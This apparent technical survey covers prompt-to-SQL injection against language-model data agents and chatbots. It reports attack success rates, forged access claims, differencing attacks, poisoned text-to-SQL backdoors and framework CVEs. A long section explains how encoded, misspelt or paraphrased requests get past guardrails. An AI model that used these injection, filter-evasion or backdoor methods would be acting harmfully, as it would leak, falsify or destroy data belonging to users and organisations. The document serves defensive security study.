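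No base model was the safest against every technique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted forged access rights, but query injection succeeded against it nearly twice as often as against DeepSeek. This may be because a more capable model makes fuller use of whatever it finds in the data, including planted SQL, though the experiment did not test this. Many techniques rarely succeeded against DataInterpreter because it often failed to connect its task to the database at all. Query injection had a 0% success rate against DeepAnalyze, but caution is unlikely to be the reason, since its small model has weak safety training, according to Wang and colleagues, and many other techniques worked against it.

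Databricks resisted most attempts to make it do something unauthorised, and in many cases its agent cited the policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep security instructions in place throughout a session. The Lisbon result seems to contradict this because the two experiments tested different things. Pedro and colleagues' rule also stopped the first attempt, but they then changed the wording until the rule failed. Wang and colleagues did not vary their payloads, so we cannot tell whether the same would happen to Databricks. They also could not see inside the service, so the model's training or a separate check may have contributed to the refusals, along with its instructions.

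Some harmful requests don't look like attacks. One payload led LAMBDA to pair every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, about 190 trillion pairs in all. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. The query only read data, so a guardrail that blocks writes would not have stopped it.

Prompt-to-SQL injection can also produce false answers, which proved easier to achieve on the commercial services than harmful queries. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a column comment contains an instruction to use revenue figures as stored, while a planted file contains an instruction to multiply them by 1.5. An agent that follows the file reports an inflated total, even though its database access is legitimate. Attacks that exploited agents' preference for documents succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks and 84%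 on BigQuery, where success meant a figure within 10% of the attacker's target. False facts placed in database fields succeeded in only 24% and 8% of tests, respectively, often because the agents never read the poisoned field.

### Over-privileged connections and combined queries

Many data agents connect to the database through one shared account. Suppose a tax office's agent works this way, and an employee asks for a data dictionary with a few sample rows from every table, which is a common request from analysts. The agent includes rows from the table of taxpayers' personal details because the shared account has permission to read that table, so the employee receives records that their own account could not have opened.

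With such a connection, the only remaining barrier is the agent's judgement of what the user may see. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on this judgement, which they call privilege scope forgery. The attacker stores a false statement about identity or access rights in the data, and the agent reads it and accepts it as valid. The Lisbon attacker made the same kind of claim in the chat. Privilege scope forgery succeeded in 24% to 56% of tests on the open-source systems and never on the two commercial ones. The researchers used the commercial systems with access rules configured in the services themselves.

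Correct permissions do not prevent the last vulnerability in the table. Suppose that the employee may see total tax by region but not any individual's tax, and that the region North has a single taxpayer. The employee asks for the total over all regions, and then for the total over all regions except North. The difference is that taxpayer's exact payment:

$$x_{\text{North}} = \sum_{\text{all regions}} x_i \; - \sum_{\text{all except North}} x_i$$

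Both queries are ordinary sums that the employee is allowed to request, so checks on the syntax tree and on permissions find nothing wrong with either. Even a rule that every total must cover a minimum number of people would allow both queries, because each total covers many taxpayers. Catching the leak requires tracking what the user has already learned in the session.

This is an old problem for statistical databases, known as a differencing attack. An agent makes the attack easier because the user can state a goal and leave the agent to plan the queries and combine the results. Leaving the planning to the agent worked in 40% of tests on DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2, but in no more than 12% with the three other base models or on the commercial services. When the attacker planned the sequence, the rates on DB-GPT ranged from 16% to 44%. The attack succeeded less often with the three newer base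 models when the whole goal was in one request, perhaps because the purpose is easier to recognise in a single request than in a series of innocent-looking questions.

### How far the results apply to models of late 2026

The models in the Lisbon experiments are several generations old, and those in the data-agent study also have successors. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attack texts had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, but that attackers who adapt their texts to the model's responses still succeed. The exact prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 would therefore probably fail today, but the attacker's method of rewording a request until it works is adaptive.

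Wang and colleagues used only fixed texts, so their 48% success rate against GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with the claim that such texts no longer work. This may be partly because their payloads matched the names and types in each database, and because query injection gives the agent SQL it might plausibly use, whereas most prompt injection tests give the model an order unrelated to its task. The generous definition of success may also have raised the figure.

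In newer experiments outside databases, the success of attacks depended heavily on the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection attacks on five models that produce compliance documents. On average, the attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials with Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, but attempts to make it falsify content worked in 45% of trials. If the same pattern holds for databases, attacks that plant false answers will keep working after orders to delete a table have stopped working. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent, but this average covers models as different as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4, so it is a poor predictor for any one of them.

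The success rates from 2023 are therefore almost useless for predicting how often attacks would succeed against a chatbot built on a model of late 2026. A successful attack can still do the same damage. The Lisbon site's database account had the right to delete, so the site would run a deletion whether the newest model or GPT-3.5 wrote it.

### Attacks planted during training

These attacks all mislead the model while it is in use. An attacker who can influence its training can instead build in a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, a word or mark that the attacker has chosen. *TrojanSQL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that backdoors could make text-to-SQL systems produce SQL injections. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method typically needed poisoned examples to make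 up half of the training data. The same paper introduces ToxicSQL, a method that needs far fewer poisoned examples.

The attacker downloads an open model and a set of training examples, each of which pairs a question with the correct query. In a few of them, the attacker adds the trigger to the question and changes the query into an injection. The attacker then trains the model on this mixture and uploads it to a public platform as a ready-made text-to-SQL model. Once a company installs it, a question that contains the trigger activates the backdoor. The question can come from the attacker or from an innocent user, because some of the triggers are just unusual punctuation, such as a doubled question mark.

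Lin and colleagues taught models four classic kinds of SQL injection. One turns the query's condition into a comment, so the database ignores it and returns every row. The others add a condition that is always true, make the database wait, or append a second statement that deletes the table. They counted an attack as successful if the query contained the injection and ran.

When 4.47% of the training data was poisoned, the best attack on T5-Base, a small language model from Google, succeeded on 85.81% of questions with the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned model answered 60.93% of questions correctly, compared with 61.51% for a clean model, so a buyer who tested only accuracy would hardly notice the difference. With 0.44% poisoned, or about 31 examples alongside 7,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 79.41% of the time, though accuracy on clean questions fell to 56.29%. At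 0.11%, or about eight examples, the backdoor did not work.

Lin and colleagues simulated a company that downloads a poisoned model and continues training it on clean data, and found that this did not remove the backdoors. One backdoor's success rate fell from 80.32% to 77.57%, while another's rose from 75.06% to 77.12%. Filtering the questions helped little against the subtler triggers. A tool designed to find triggers flagged 8% of the clean questions but none of those that ended in a colon, which was one of the triggers.

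Three tools that analyse SQL code also missed every injection, which is not very alarming because such tools check style and common errors. For a query that would stall the database, for example, SQLFluff reported that a keyword should start on a new line. A parser that permits only a single read-only statement would stop the appended deletion, but not a query that lacks its condition, because a query for every row is valid SQL and sometimes what a user wants.

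The models in these experiments had between 60 million and 8 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of late 2026. The results apply most directly to companies that download a specialised model from a stranger or train one on public examples. If a company uses a commercial model through its developer's service, an attacker can't swap in a poisoned copy without redirecting the company's requests to another server. Lin and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could slip similar examples into the training data of a large commercial model.

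## Which products and frameworks have had the flaw?

Commercial products had this flaw before the Lisbon group attacked its job site. In *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022), Peng, Zhang and colleagues got six products to produce harmful SQL. They presented the peer-reviewed version at a software reliability conference in October 2023. Most later cases come from public vulnerability records for open-source frameworks.

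### Baidu-UNIT and five translation tools

Baidu-UNIT is a Chinese platform for building chatbots, with clients in banking, telecommunications and aviation. A client uploads a table of business facts, such as a car dealer's models and prices. The platform then sets up a text-to-SQL chatbot for the client's customers.

As a precaution, Baidu had made the database read-only, and its platform withheld results that contained details of the database itself. The platform also appeared to strip characters such as quotation marks from each question before the text-to-SQL model received it. However, it left text unchanged if the text matched a cell in the uploaded table. Peng and colleagues uploaded a table of Harry Potter characters with attack text in place of one wizard's affiliation, and asked which wizard had that affiliation. The platform copied the attack text into the query, where a quotation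 mark in the text closed the value and the database executed the rest.

Since the platform withheld direct results, the researchers used blind injection, an old technique for learning a secret from yes-or-no answers. The chatbot listed all four wizards in the table if a guess was right, and replied that it had found no matching data if the guess was wrong. The researchers worked out the database's name, its software version and the account name, which included a private network address.

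They also sent a query that repeats a trivial operation 10¹⁶ times, which they estimated could occupy a modest server for nearly four years. The chatbot reported an internal error, and one server in the cluster appeared to stop working. Blocking writes did not protect against this query or the one that stalled LAMBDA.

Peng and colleagues chose not to try to read stored records, so their test doesn't show whether an attacker could have reached other clients' data. The database's name suggested that Baidu kept it in a sandbox, apart from its other services, but Baidu's security centre still rated every flaw they reported "Highly Dangerous". In the test, the researchers controlled both the table and the question. A malicious client could have put Baidu's server at risk by uploading the text directly, whereas a bank's customer would have needed some way to get it into the bank's table.

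The other five products were ChatGPT, as of February 2023, and four smaller services, AI2SQL, AIHelperBot, Text2SQL and Toolske. They only translated questions into SQL and left the user to run it, so the researchers ran the output on their own server. All five wrote queries that revealed details of the server, overloaded it, or deleted the system database that holds its accounts. This is weaker evidence than the Baidu test, because someone who attacks such a tool harms only their own database unless a developer has connected the output to someone else's database.

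AI2SQL once added an always-true condition, a pattern typical of SQL injection, although neither the question nor the table contained one. The researchers suspect that the underlying model learned the pattern from its training data. The query was not valid SQL, so it would have done no harm.

### LangChain and LlamaIndex

Most publicly reported software flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies the same flaw across databases. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes each flaw and usually scores its severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects what an attacker could do, not how often attackers have exploited the flaw.

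In April 2023, NVIDIA's security testers reported a flaw in LangChain's `SQLDatabaseChain`. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that the chain ran whatever SQL the model returned. An instruction to ignore the prompt template was enough to make the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, return the attacker's SQL. The testers found the same pattern in two other LangChain chains, one that ran Python code and one that fetched web addresses.

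NVD's *CVE-2023-36189*, published in July 2023, lists LangChain versions before 0.0.247 as vulnerable and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. The score reflects only the exposure of data, although a chain that runs any SQL can also delete tables if the database account allows it. LangChain removed the chain from its core library, which protected developers who didn't need it but didn't make the chain itself safe. NVIDIA noted that developers could still import it from older versions, and advised those who needed the function to consider writing their own.

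NVIDIA cites this flaw as CVE-2023-32785. The CVE programme later rejected that number as a duplicate, according to *GSD-2023-32785*, a record kept by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues give a third number, CVE-2024-36189, which is probably a misprint because it differs from the official number only in the year.

LlamaIndex, the other framework in the Lisbon study, got its entry in January 2024. NVD's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024) lists five affected components that turn English into SQL, in versions up to 0.9.34. In NVD's example, someone asks in plain English to delete a table of students, which resembles the Lisbon group's simplest attack. OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), from a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the last affected revision of the code rather than a fixed version.

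In October 2024, LangChain received another CVE entry, for `GraphCypherQAChain`, which queries a graph database (a store of items and the relationships between them). NVD's *CVE-2024-8309* calls the flaw SQL injection, although the chain writes its queries in a different language, Cypher. The attack works the same way, because the chain runs a query that an attacker's prompt has shaped. The attacker could read, change or delete data, and could reach other customers' data on a shared system.

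Experts disagreed widely about how serious the flaw was. NVD scored it 9.8, assuming an easy attack over the network that does severe damage. Huntr, the platform that registered the flaw, scored it 4.9, assuming a difficult attack that requires local access and does limited damage. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low because LangChain's documentation already told developers to set up access controls, and because an attacker needs an endpoint that accepts users' input. The low rating is reasonable for a company that followed the documentation, but NVD's score is more accurate for a public chatbot whose database account has broad permissions.

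In LangChain's current code, the chain won't start until the developer sets an option named `allow_dangerous_requests`, and the error message includes advice to narrow the account's permissions. LangChain's *GraphCypherQAChain* documentation describes this as a "forced user opt-in". The option makes the danger hard to overlook, but it doesn't restrict the queries. Version numbers may also mislead developers. *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an entry in the software company GitLab's advisory database, lists 0.2.0 as the fixed version, but its description names 0.2.5 as vulnerable.

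### Neuron and SQLBot

Neuron, a PHP framework for building agents, included a database tool that was supposed to be read-only. The tool checked the first word of each statement and searched the rest for keywords on a deny-list. But MySQL, the database the tool was built for, has a form of `SELECT` that writes the result to a file, and the check allowed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509*, published in December 2025, an attacker who could influence the agent might therefore write files to the database server.

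According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025), the attacker could also run programs on the machine by placing a file where the web server would execute it. This works only if the database account has permission to write files and the server's settings allow it. Neuron's developers fixed the tool in version 2.8.12.

Neuron's tool for changing data got a separate vulnerability entry at the same time. GCVE's *CVE-2025-67510* (2025), from a European vulnerability database, calls the tool a "footgun", slang for something that makes it easy for its users to harm themselves. The tool allowed destructive SQL when a developer exposed it to untrusted prompts. Packagist's *PKSA-v9n6-t7d1-c4nb Security Advisory*, from the main repository of PHP packages, rates this as critical and lists versions up to 2.8.11 as affected. Unlike the read-only tool, this one was meant to change data, so the danger came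 from how much SQL it would run and who could prompt the agent.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33324*, published in May 2026, describes two faults in versions up to 1.7.0 of SQLBot, a complete text-to-SQL system. SQLBot put the user's question into the prompt without filtering it and ran the model's SQL without checking it. The missing check on the SQL matters more, because every text-to-SQL system has to give the model the user's question in some form.

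The attacker must be logged in to SQLBot. If SQLBot is connected to a PostgreSQL database, the attacker may be able to use a database command to run programs on the server, and so control more than the data. PostgreSQL reserves this command for superusers and accounts with a special role, so the attack can go this far only if SQLBot connects through an over-privileged account. GitHub, which registered the flaw, scored it 9.4, and SQLBot's developers fixed it in version 1.7.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33324* tags the developers' advisory as "exploit", the label for a page that shows how to carry out an attack. SQLBot's flaw repeated a mistake that NVIDIA had reported in LangChain's SQL chain three years earlier.

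### Which flaws could parameters have prevented?

Software that includes AI can also have ordinary SQL injection flaws. In September 2026, the security team of Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites, published *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026), an advisory about a module that connects sites to AI services. The module can store data for AI-assisted search in a PostgreSQL database. Its code built queries from search filters without sufficiently cleaning the filter values, so an attacker could inject SQL without logging in or getting a language model to write or misunderstand anything. The flaw, CVE-2026-87936, affects versions before 1.3.7 and versions from 1.4.0 up to but not including 1.4.3.

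This table sorts the cases by who decided the structure of the query:

| Case | Who decided the structure | Would parameters have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-UNIT | Text-to-SQL model | Yes, if the platform had sent the affiliation separately |
| LangChain, SQL chain | Language model | No |
| LlamaIndex | Language model | No |
| LangChain, graph chain | Language model | No |
| Neuron, both tools | Language model | No |
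| SQLBot | Language model | No |
| Drupal module | Programmer | Yes |

Baidu-UNIT had a statement design, in which the model writes the whole query, but the attack text had to break out of a value, as in classic SQL injection. Peng and colleagues propose extracting such values from the question and sending them to the database only as data, an idea they took from prepared statements. The database would then have treated their attack text as the name of an affiliation. This defense would not help against someone who asks LlamaIndex to delete a table.

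None of the CVE entries in the table involves a pure value design, in which a programmer writes the query and the model only fills in values. Such flaws are not necessarily rare. Someone who reports a mishandled value has little reason to mention that a model supplied it, so the flaw may appear in vulnerability databases as ordinary SQL injection.

*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that agents had sent SQL injection attempts to American and Canadian government websites. That is a different problem, because those agents were the attackers, not a way for an attacker to reach their own applications' databases.

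### How much damage has anyone documented?

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes a demonstration attack on Pandora, a test agent that Sean Park of the security firm Trend Micro built and connected to a sample database of customers and employees. The agent refused a customer's direct request for employee records, but only an instruction in the prompt restricted access to them. When the customer supplied invented examples of questions and answers that linked his name to the restricted tables, the model treated the tables as open to him.

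Park also describes an attack on a company's own staff. An outsider leaves an instruction in a customer's feedback form or delivery note. When a customer service representative asks for that customer's purchases, the agent reads the instruction and emails the representative's colleagues a fake security notice with a malicious link. In a variant, the attacker's text enters a data store that the agent searches by meaning, so anyone who asks about a similar title may retrieve it. These attacks need an agent that can send email or a data store that outsiders can add to, and Park demonstrated them on an agent built for research, not on a product.

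There is much less evidence of real victims. Pedro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way "remain rare". They suggest that this is because companies disclose little and such systems are fairly new, but they tested neither explanation. The second gets weaker every year, because LangChain's flaw has been public since 2023. Attacks themselves may also be uncommon, for example because many text-to-SQL systems serve only a company's own employees.

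The official records do not settle whether attackers have exploited these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), from a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the exploitation status of LangChain's SQL flaw as "none". For the LlamaIndex flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024) shows that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, knew of a proof of concept, which is a demonstration rather than an attack on a victim. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) indicates that the graph chain's flaw is not on the list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. But CISA recorded the LlamaIndex status within a day or so of the flaw's publication, and the LangChain status dates from October 2024, so later attacks could be missing from both.

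The flaws are also difficult to count. NVD lists the flaw in Neuron's read-only tool under code injection, so a search for SQL injection by category would miss it. CVE numbers mostly go to software that other people install, so if a company builds its own chatbot and gives it a powerful database account, the mistake will usually get no number, even if an attacker exploits it.

Pedro and colleagues' remark concerns only destroyed databases, the easiest damage to notice. If someone reads another customer's records through a chatbot, the database receives a valid query from the application's usual account, and no data is lost. To detect this, a company would need to store the conversation with the query and compare both with what that user was allowed to see.

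## How can encoded input pass a guardrail and still reach the database?

In a text-to-SQL system, an input filter examines the characters of the user's request, but the database runs a query that the model writes based on what the request means. If a user changes the wording or characters until the filter allows the request, the model may still write the query that the filter was supposed to prevent.

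### A filter that blocks one word

Suppose that the site where people list their belongings puts a deny-list in front of its chatbot, and that the list has a single word on it, "kettle". Wiley, who owns a kettle, tries three requests:

| Wiley's request | Filter | Query that the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Have I listed my kettle? | Blocks it | None |
| Have I listed the thing I boil water in? | Allows it | `SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'kettle';` |
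| What have I listed? | Allows it | `SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley';` |

The second request doesn't contain the forbidden word, but the query does, because the model translated wiley into it. The developer could catch this by applying the same deny-list to the query. That wouldn't catch the third request, where the word appears in neither the question nor the query, and the database returns the kettle along with the lamp. The filter would also block a musician's harmless question about kettle drums.

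Nobody is harmed here, because the kettle is wiley's own. But if the forbidden word were "delete", a synonym would get past the filter in the same way, and the model could still write the matching SQL statement.

### The condition for a successful attack

Let *x* be the user's request, *m* the model and *q* = *m*(*x*) the query that it writes. Let *R*ᵤ be the set of queries that user *u* is entitled to run. An attack gets past the guardrails if the input check allows the request, the output check allows the query, and the query goes beyond the user's rights:

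$$C_{\text{in}}(x) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{out}}(m(x)) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad m(x) \notin R_u$$

Wiley's second request meets the first condition. It also meets the second if nothing checks the query, but it doesn't meet the third. If he asked what anna had listed, that request would meet all three.

An ideal input check would allow a request exactly when the resulting query is within the user's rights:

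$$C_{\text{in}}(x) = \text{allow} \iff m(x) \in R_u$$

The right-hand side contains *m*, so an input check has to predict what query the model will write from the request. Checking the output is easier because the query already exists.

The query is hard to predict partly because it depends not only on the request but also on the schema, the developer's instructions and, in an agent, the rows that earlier queries returned. The model may also write different queries for the same request.

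Models also differ in which encodings they can decode. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested models on instructions written in characters that screens don't display, using 270 test cases and two encodings. OpenAI's models tended to decode one encoding and Anthropic's models the other. If a developer changes the model behind a chatbot, a filter that was adequate for the old model may therefore miss attacks that work on the new one.

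Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, compare the problem with deciding what a computer program will do without running it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can do this for every program and every non-trivial question about its behaviour. A prompt can contain instructions that work like a program, such as a rule for decoding the rest of the text. Glukhov and colleagues argue that the only way to find out the result of such instructions is to run the model. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept inputs of limited length, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is also hard in practice, especially when the program's author is trying to avoid detection.

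### Kinds of disguise

A disguise works if something after the check undoes it. In most cases this is the model, but the database can also do it:

| Disguise | What the attacker changes | What recovers the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible encoding | A fixed rule replaces all the characters, as in a cipher or in Base64, a common way to write data as plain letters and digits. | The model decodes the text. |
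| Altered or invisible characters | Lookalike characters replace some letters, or the text contains characters that screens don't display. | The model reads through the changes. |
| Misspelling | A forbidden word has a letter missing or out of place. | The model corrects it. |
| Paraphrase | Different words, or another language, express the same request. | The model understands both versions. |
| Benign frame | A harmless task or a plausible reason surrounds the request. | The model carries out the whole request. |
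| Alternative spelling in SQL | The query expresses the same operation in another permitted form. | The database's parser reads both forms. |

*SoK*, a classification of prompt injection attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), groups the first four under obfuscation, which changes the form of an instruction but keeps its meaning. It attributes the success of obfuscation to a gap between the text that defences inspect and the text that the model can read. It puts benign frames in separate classes, depending on whether the attacker invents a situation, such as a game, or gives a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority. Decoding the input does not help against these frames because they are not encoded.

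Guardrails often miss encoded input because of how they were trained. *DecipherGuard* (2025) gives the example of LlamaGuard, an open model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Its developers trained it on English, so it can miss requests in Base64, a simple cipher or a less common language such as Zulu. The chatbot's own model may be able to read all of these.

Disguising a request can also make the chatbot less likely to refuse it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) explains that models may become more vulnerable as a request differs more from the examples in their safety training. The model has learned to read the disguised text, but safety training may not have taught it to refuse the request. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

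Still, a model can understand a disguised instruction without obeying it. In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), researchers put sensitive phrases in code comments, with digits and symbols replacing some letters, and asked models to analyse the code. Such spelling can get past a simple keyword filter and still be clear to a model, but it did not lead the models to plan the actions described. The models only had to write an analysis and had no tools, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that turns requests into queries.

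Attackers seem to use obfuscation mainly when they have to get past a filter. Damianakis and Psounis found it in 5% of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, but in 69% of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. These figures include failed attempts, and only about 2% of the entries to this and a similar competition achieved their goal. Only one of thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products used obfuscation, or two if variants count. Damianakis and Psounis caution that this set is small and mostly involves systems connected to tools.

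Attackers used alternate encodings in SQL injection long before language models existed. *When Prompts Become Payloads* (Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the classic types of the attack. The attacker writes a command in a format that the filter doesn't recognise but the database still accepts. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported in mid-2026 that coding agents have the same weakness, because many filters check the raw text of a command, but the shell rewrites that text before executing the command.

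### What has to survive the model

An attacker injecting SQL through a value needs exact characters to reach the query. If the model drops a quotation mark, adds a backslash or changes the spacing, the attack may cause an error or do nothing. The model's tendency to reword input therefore gives some accidental protection in a value design, where the model only supplies values for a query that a programmer wrote.

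In *Tricking AI to Enable SQL Injection Attacks*, Mohamed describes testing a client's service for the security company Synack without knowing at first that a language model was writing the queries. A single quotation mark caused an SQL error, the usual sign of an injection flaw, and an automated tool confirmed the flaw but couldn't extract any data. He then sent identical requests that should have made the database pause, but it sometimes paused, sometimes returned an error and sometimes answered normally. After about eight hours, he worked out that a model was reinterpreting his text each time.

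Mohamed then wrote instructions for the model instead of trying to get exact SQL past it. The system refused queries that named the database's internal catalogue, which lists its tables. When he misspelt the name, his text passed the check, and the model then corrected the spelling in the query. The same kind of rewriting had spoiled his first attacks. He reports that he went on to extract the database's contents, though his method still failed on some runs.

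In a statement design, the model writes the whole query, so it only has to preserve the meaning of the attacker's input. For example, the Lisbon group asked its chatbot in plain English to change a user's phone number. The request contained no SQL for the model to corrupt, and any query that changed the number would work, whatever its spacing or the order of its conditions.

The difference can be written in terms of probabilities. Let *s* be the exact text that a classic injection needs, and let *E* be the set of all queries that would achieve the attacker's goal. The chances of success in a single attempt, if the guardrails allow it, are:

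$$p_{\text{exact}} = \Pr[\,m(x) \text{ contains } s\,] \qquad p_{\text{meaning}} = \Pr[\,m(x) \in E\,]$$

The set *E* usually contains many queries, so the model has many ways to give the attacker what they want.

Encoding can sometimes also help an attacker preserve exact characters, because a standard encoding has only one correct decoding and a model that follows it does not reword the text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that a model may generate, decode, transform or preserve an attacker's text. They describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat website in which the prompt contained a script in Base64 and asked the model to return only the decoded text. The model did so, and the web page ran the script in the user's browser. A filter that checked the prompt for scripts would have found only letters and digits.

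The same method could get a quotation mark past an input filter in a value design, and the decoded value could then inject SQL unless the application passes it as a parameter. If nothing decodes the text, it is harmless either way, because the database only compares item names with a meaningless string.

Combining a malicious request with an ordinary question can be enough to get it past a filter. Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* describes a chatbot with a filter that classified each request as malicious or not. The filter rejected all the tester's obvious attacks, but the tester then asked how many AI projects an organisation had and added a request to describe one of the database's tables. The filter allowed this, and the chatbot returned the table's structure.

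The tester doesn't call this conventional SQL injection, because he sent no SQL to the database himself. But his prompt contained a short database command, so the attack doesn't show that plain English alone would have worked. The attack revealed how the data was organised, and the report doesn't describe any access to stored records. The attack also shows why it is difficult to judge a request by its apparent intent, because most of this request was harmless.

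### Normalising before checking

Web developers have long had a rule of converting disguised input to one standard form before checking it. The conversion is called normalisation or canonicalisation. MITRE's *CWE-180* lists checking input before converting it as a software weakness. OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a guide to secure coding, gives the example of a program that has to stop users from requesting files outside a certain folder. A user can write the characters that lead out of the folder in more than one way. If the program looks for those characters before converting the text, it may miss them and then create the forbidden path during the conversion.

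GCVE's *CWE-180* adds that a program should not decode the same input twice. A second decoding after the check could turn harmless-looking text into something dangerous, bypassing even an allow-list.

An input filter for a chatbot can follow the first part of this advice by converting capital letters to lower case, removing invisible characters, replacing lookalike letters with ordinary ones and decoding common encodings such as Base64. It can then catch disguised forbidden words that a simpler filter would miss. Damianakis and Psounis recommend this kind of normalisation against obfuscation. When they classify an attack, they also decode any hidden text first, because their other tests depend on the real instruction.

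The second part of the advice is harder to follow in a text-to-SQL system than in an ordinary web application, where developers can find every place the program decodes text and put the check after the last one. The model may decode the text again after the check, and nobody has a complete list of the encodings it can read.

Attackers can also apply one encoding on top of another. With ten known encodings and up to three layers, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible sequences. A filter can handle these by decoding one layer at a time until the text stops changing. But it cannot have a decoder ready for an encoding that the attacker invents and explains to the model in the prompt, a possibility Glukhov and colleagues describe.

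Blocking anything that looks encoded is simpler, but it would also block harmless requests. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, pairs each risky kind of encoded request with a harmless one. For example, a user may want to decode a friendly greeting or ask why web addresses contain a code in place of a space. Few people need to do this with a chatbot that answers questions about sales, so its developer could block encoded text with little inconvenience to users. The filter would still have to recognise order numbers and product codes, which can look like encoded text.

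A filter can also look for unusual text without being able to decode it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token. A common word is often a single token, while scrambled letters usually break into many short ones, so an encoded request tends to have fewer characters per token than ordinary English. A paraphrased request has a normal ratio because it is still ordinary English.

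### Why normalisation cannot cover every paraphrase

Motlagh and colleagues' first guardrail converts each request to lower case and compares it with a list of words, including "drop", "delete" and "ignore", so an attacker can't get past it just by changing the capitals. But one attack in their dataset asks in plain language for a way to find table names while avoiding the usual SQL terms. This request contains no special characters to remove or encoded text to decode.

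The guardrail also flags certain characters as suspicious, including the apostrophe in *The Handmaid's Tale*, but in this design a flagged request only goes on to the next check.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could steal a company's data, got past a more advanced filter with no encoding and every word in its standard form. The malicious email seemed to address its human recipient rather than the assistant. Damianakis and Psounis explain that this wording helped it get past a classifier, and that the email presented its instructions as routine steps.

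To normalise paraphrases, a program would have to turn all sentences with the same meaning into one standard sentence. It would need to know the database's schema and understand language about as well as the chatbot's model does. A text-to-SQL model already does something close to this. For example, a good model writes the same query for "Have I listed my kettle?" and "Have I listed the thing I boil water in?" The query is therefore the closest thing to a standard form that the system produces, and the old rule of normalising before checking suggests putting the main check on the query.

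SQL queries also vary in form, but far less than English sentences, and a program that checks the syntax tree can ignore superficial differences. A deny-list of words is a poor substitute for that check, even when applied to the generated query. Motlagh and colleagues' list for generated queries includes `JOIN`, `GROUP` and `BY`, which many ordinary business questions need. A company that used the whole list would block queries for monthly sales totals unless it made exceptions.

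### Could a better filter solve the problem?

A filter as capable as the chatbot's model might decode every input that the model can, but it would cost about as much to run, so many developers choose a smaller one. Motlagh and colleagues, for example, used Phi-3-mini, a small model that can run without a graphics processor, to check requests before they reached GPT-4o.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) start from any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts and construct a model and a set of harmful prompts for it. They prove that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

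Their proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to start with a number *a* and square it *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N$$

The person who made the puzzle knows the prime factors of *N* and can take a shortcut. Anyone else is believed to need all *t* steps, even with many computers running in parallel. The model has time to complete these steps and recover the instruction, but the filter must decide before it could finish them.

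The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, and the result depends on unproven assumptions about cryptography. An attacker doesn't need such puzzles against a real text-to-SQL system while paraphrases still work. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that a filter that uses little compute can protect any model, however well its developers train it.

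Similar results exist for output checks, but they matter less for generated SQL. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter cannot reliably judge the meaning of a model's output if the recipient may know a secret way to decode it, because any innocent text could then encode a forbidden one. A database interprets a query only by the rules of its SQL dialect, which the filter can also use. But a person reading the chatbot's reply may know another way to decode it. If wiley asks for anna's email address in a cipher that he describes, a filter that looks for email addresses may not recognise it.

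Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful outputs cannot be detected efficiently, but only where it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Whether a query deletes a table or reads a forbidden column is easy to determine from its structure and the user's permissions. It is much harder to recognise that several permitted totals together reveal one person's tax payment, or that a correct query has returned a row containing false information that someone planted.

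## How well do guardrails detect disguised requests?

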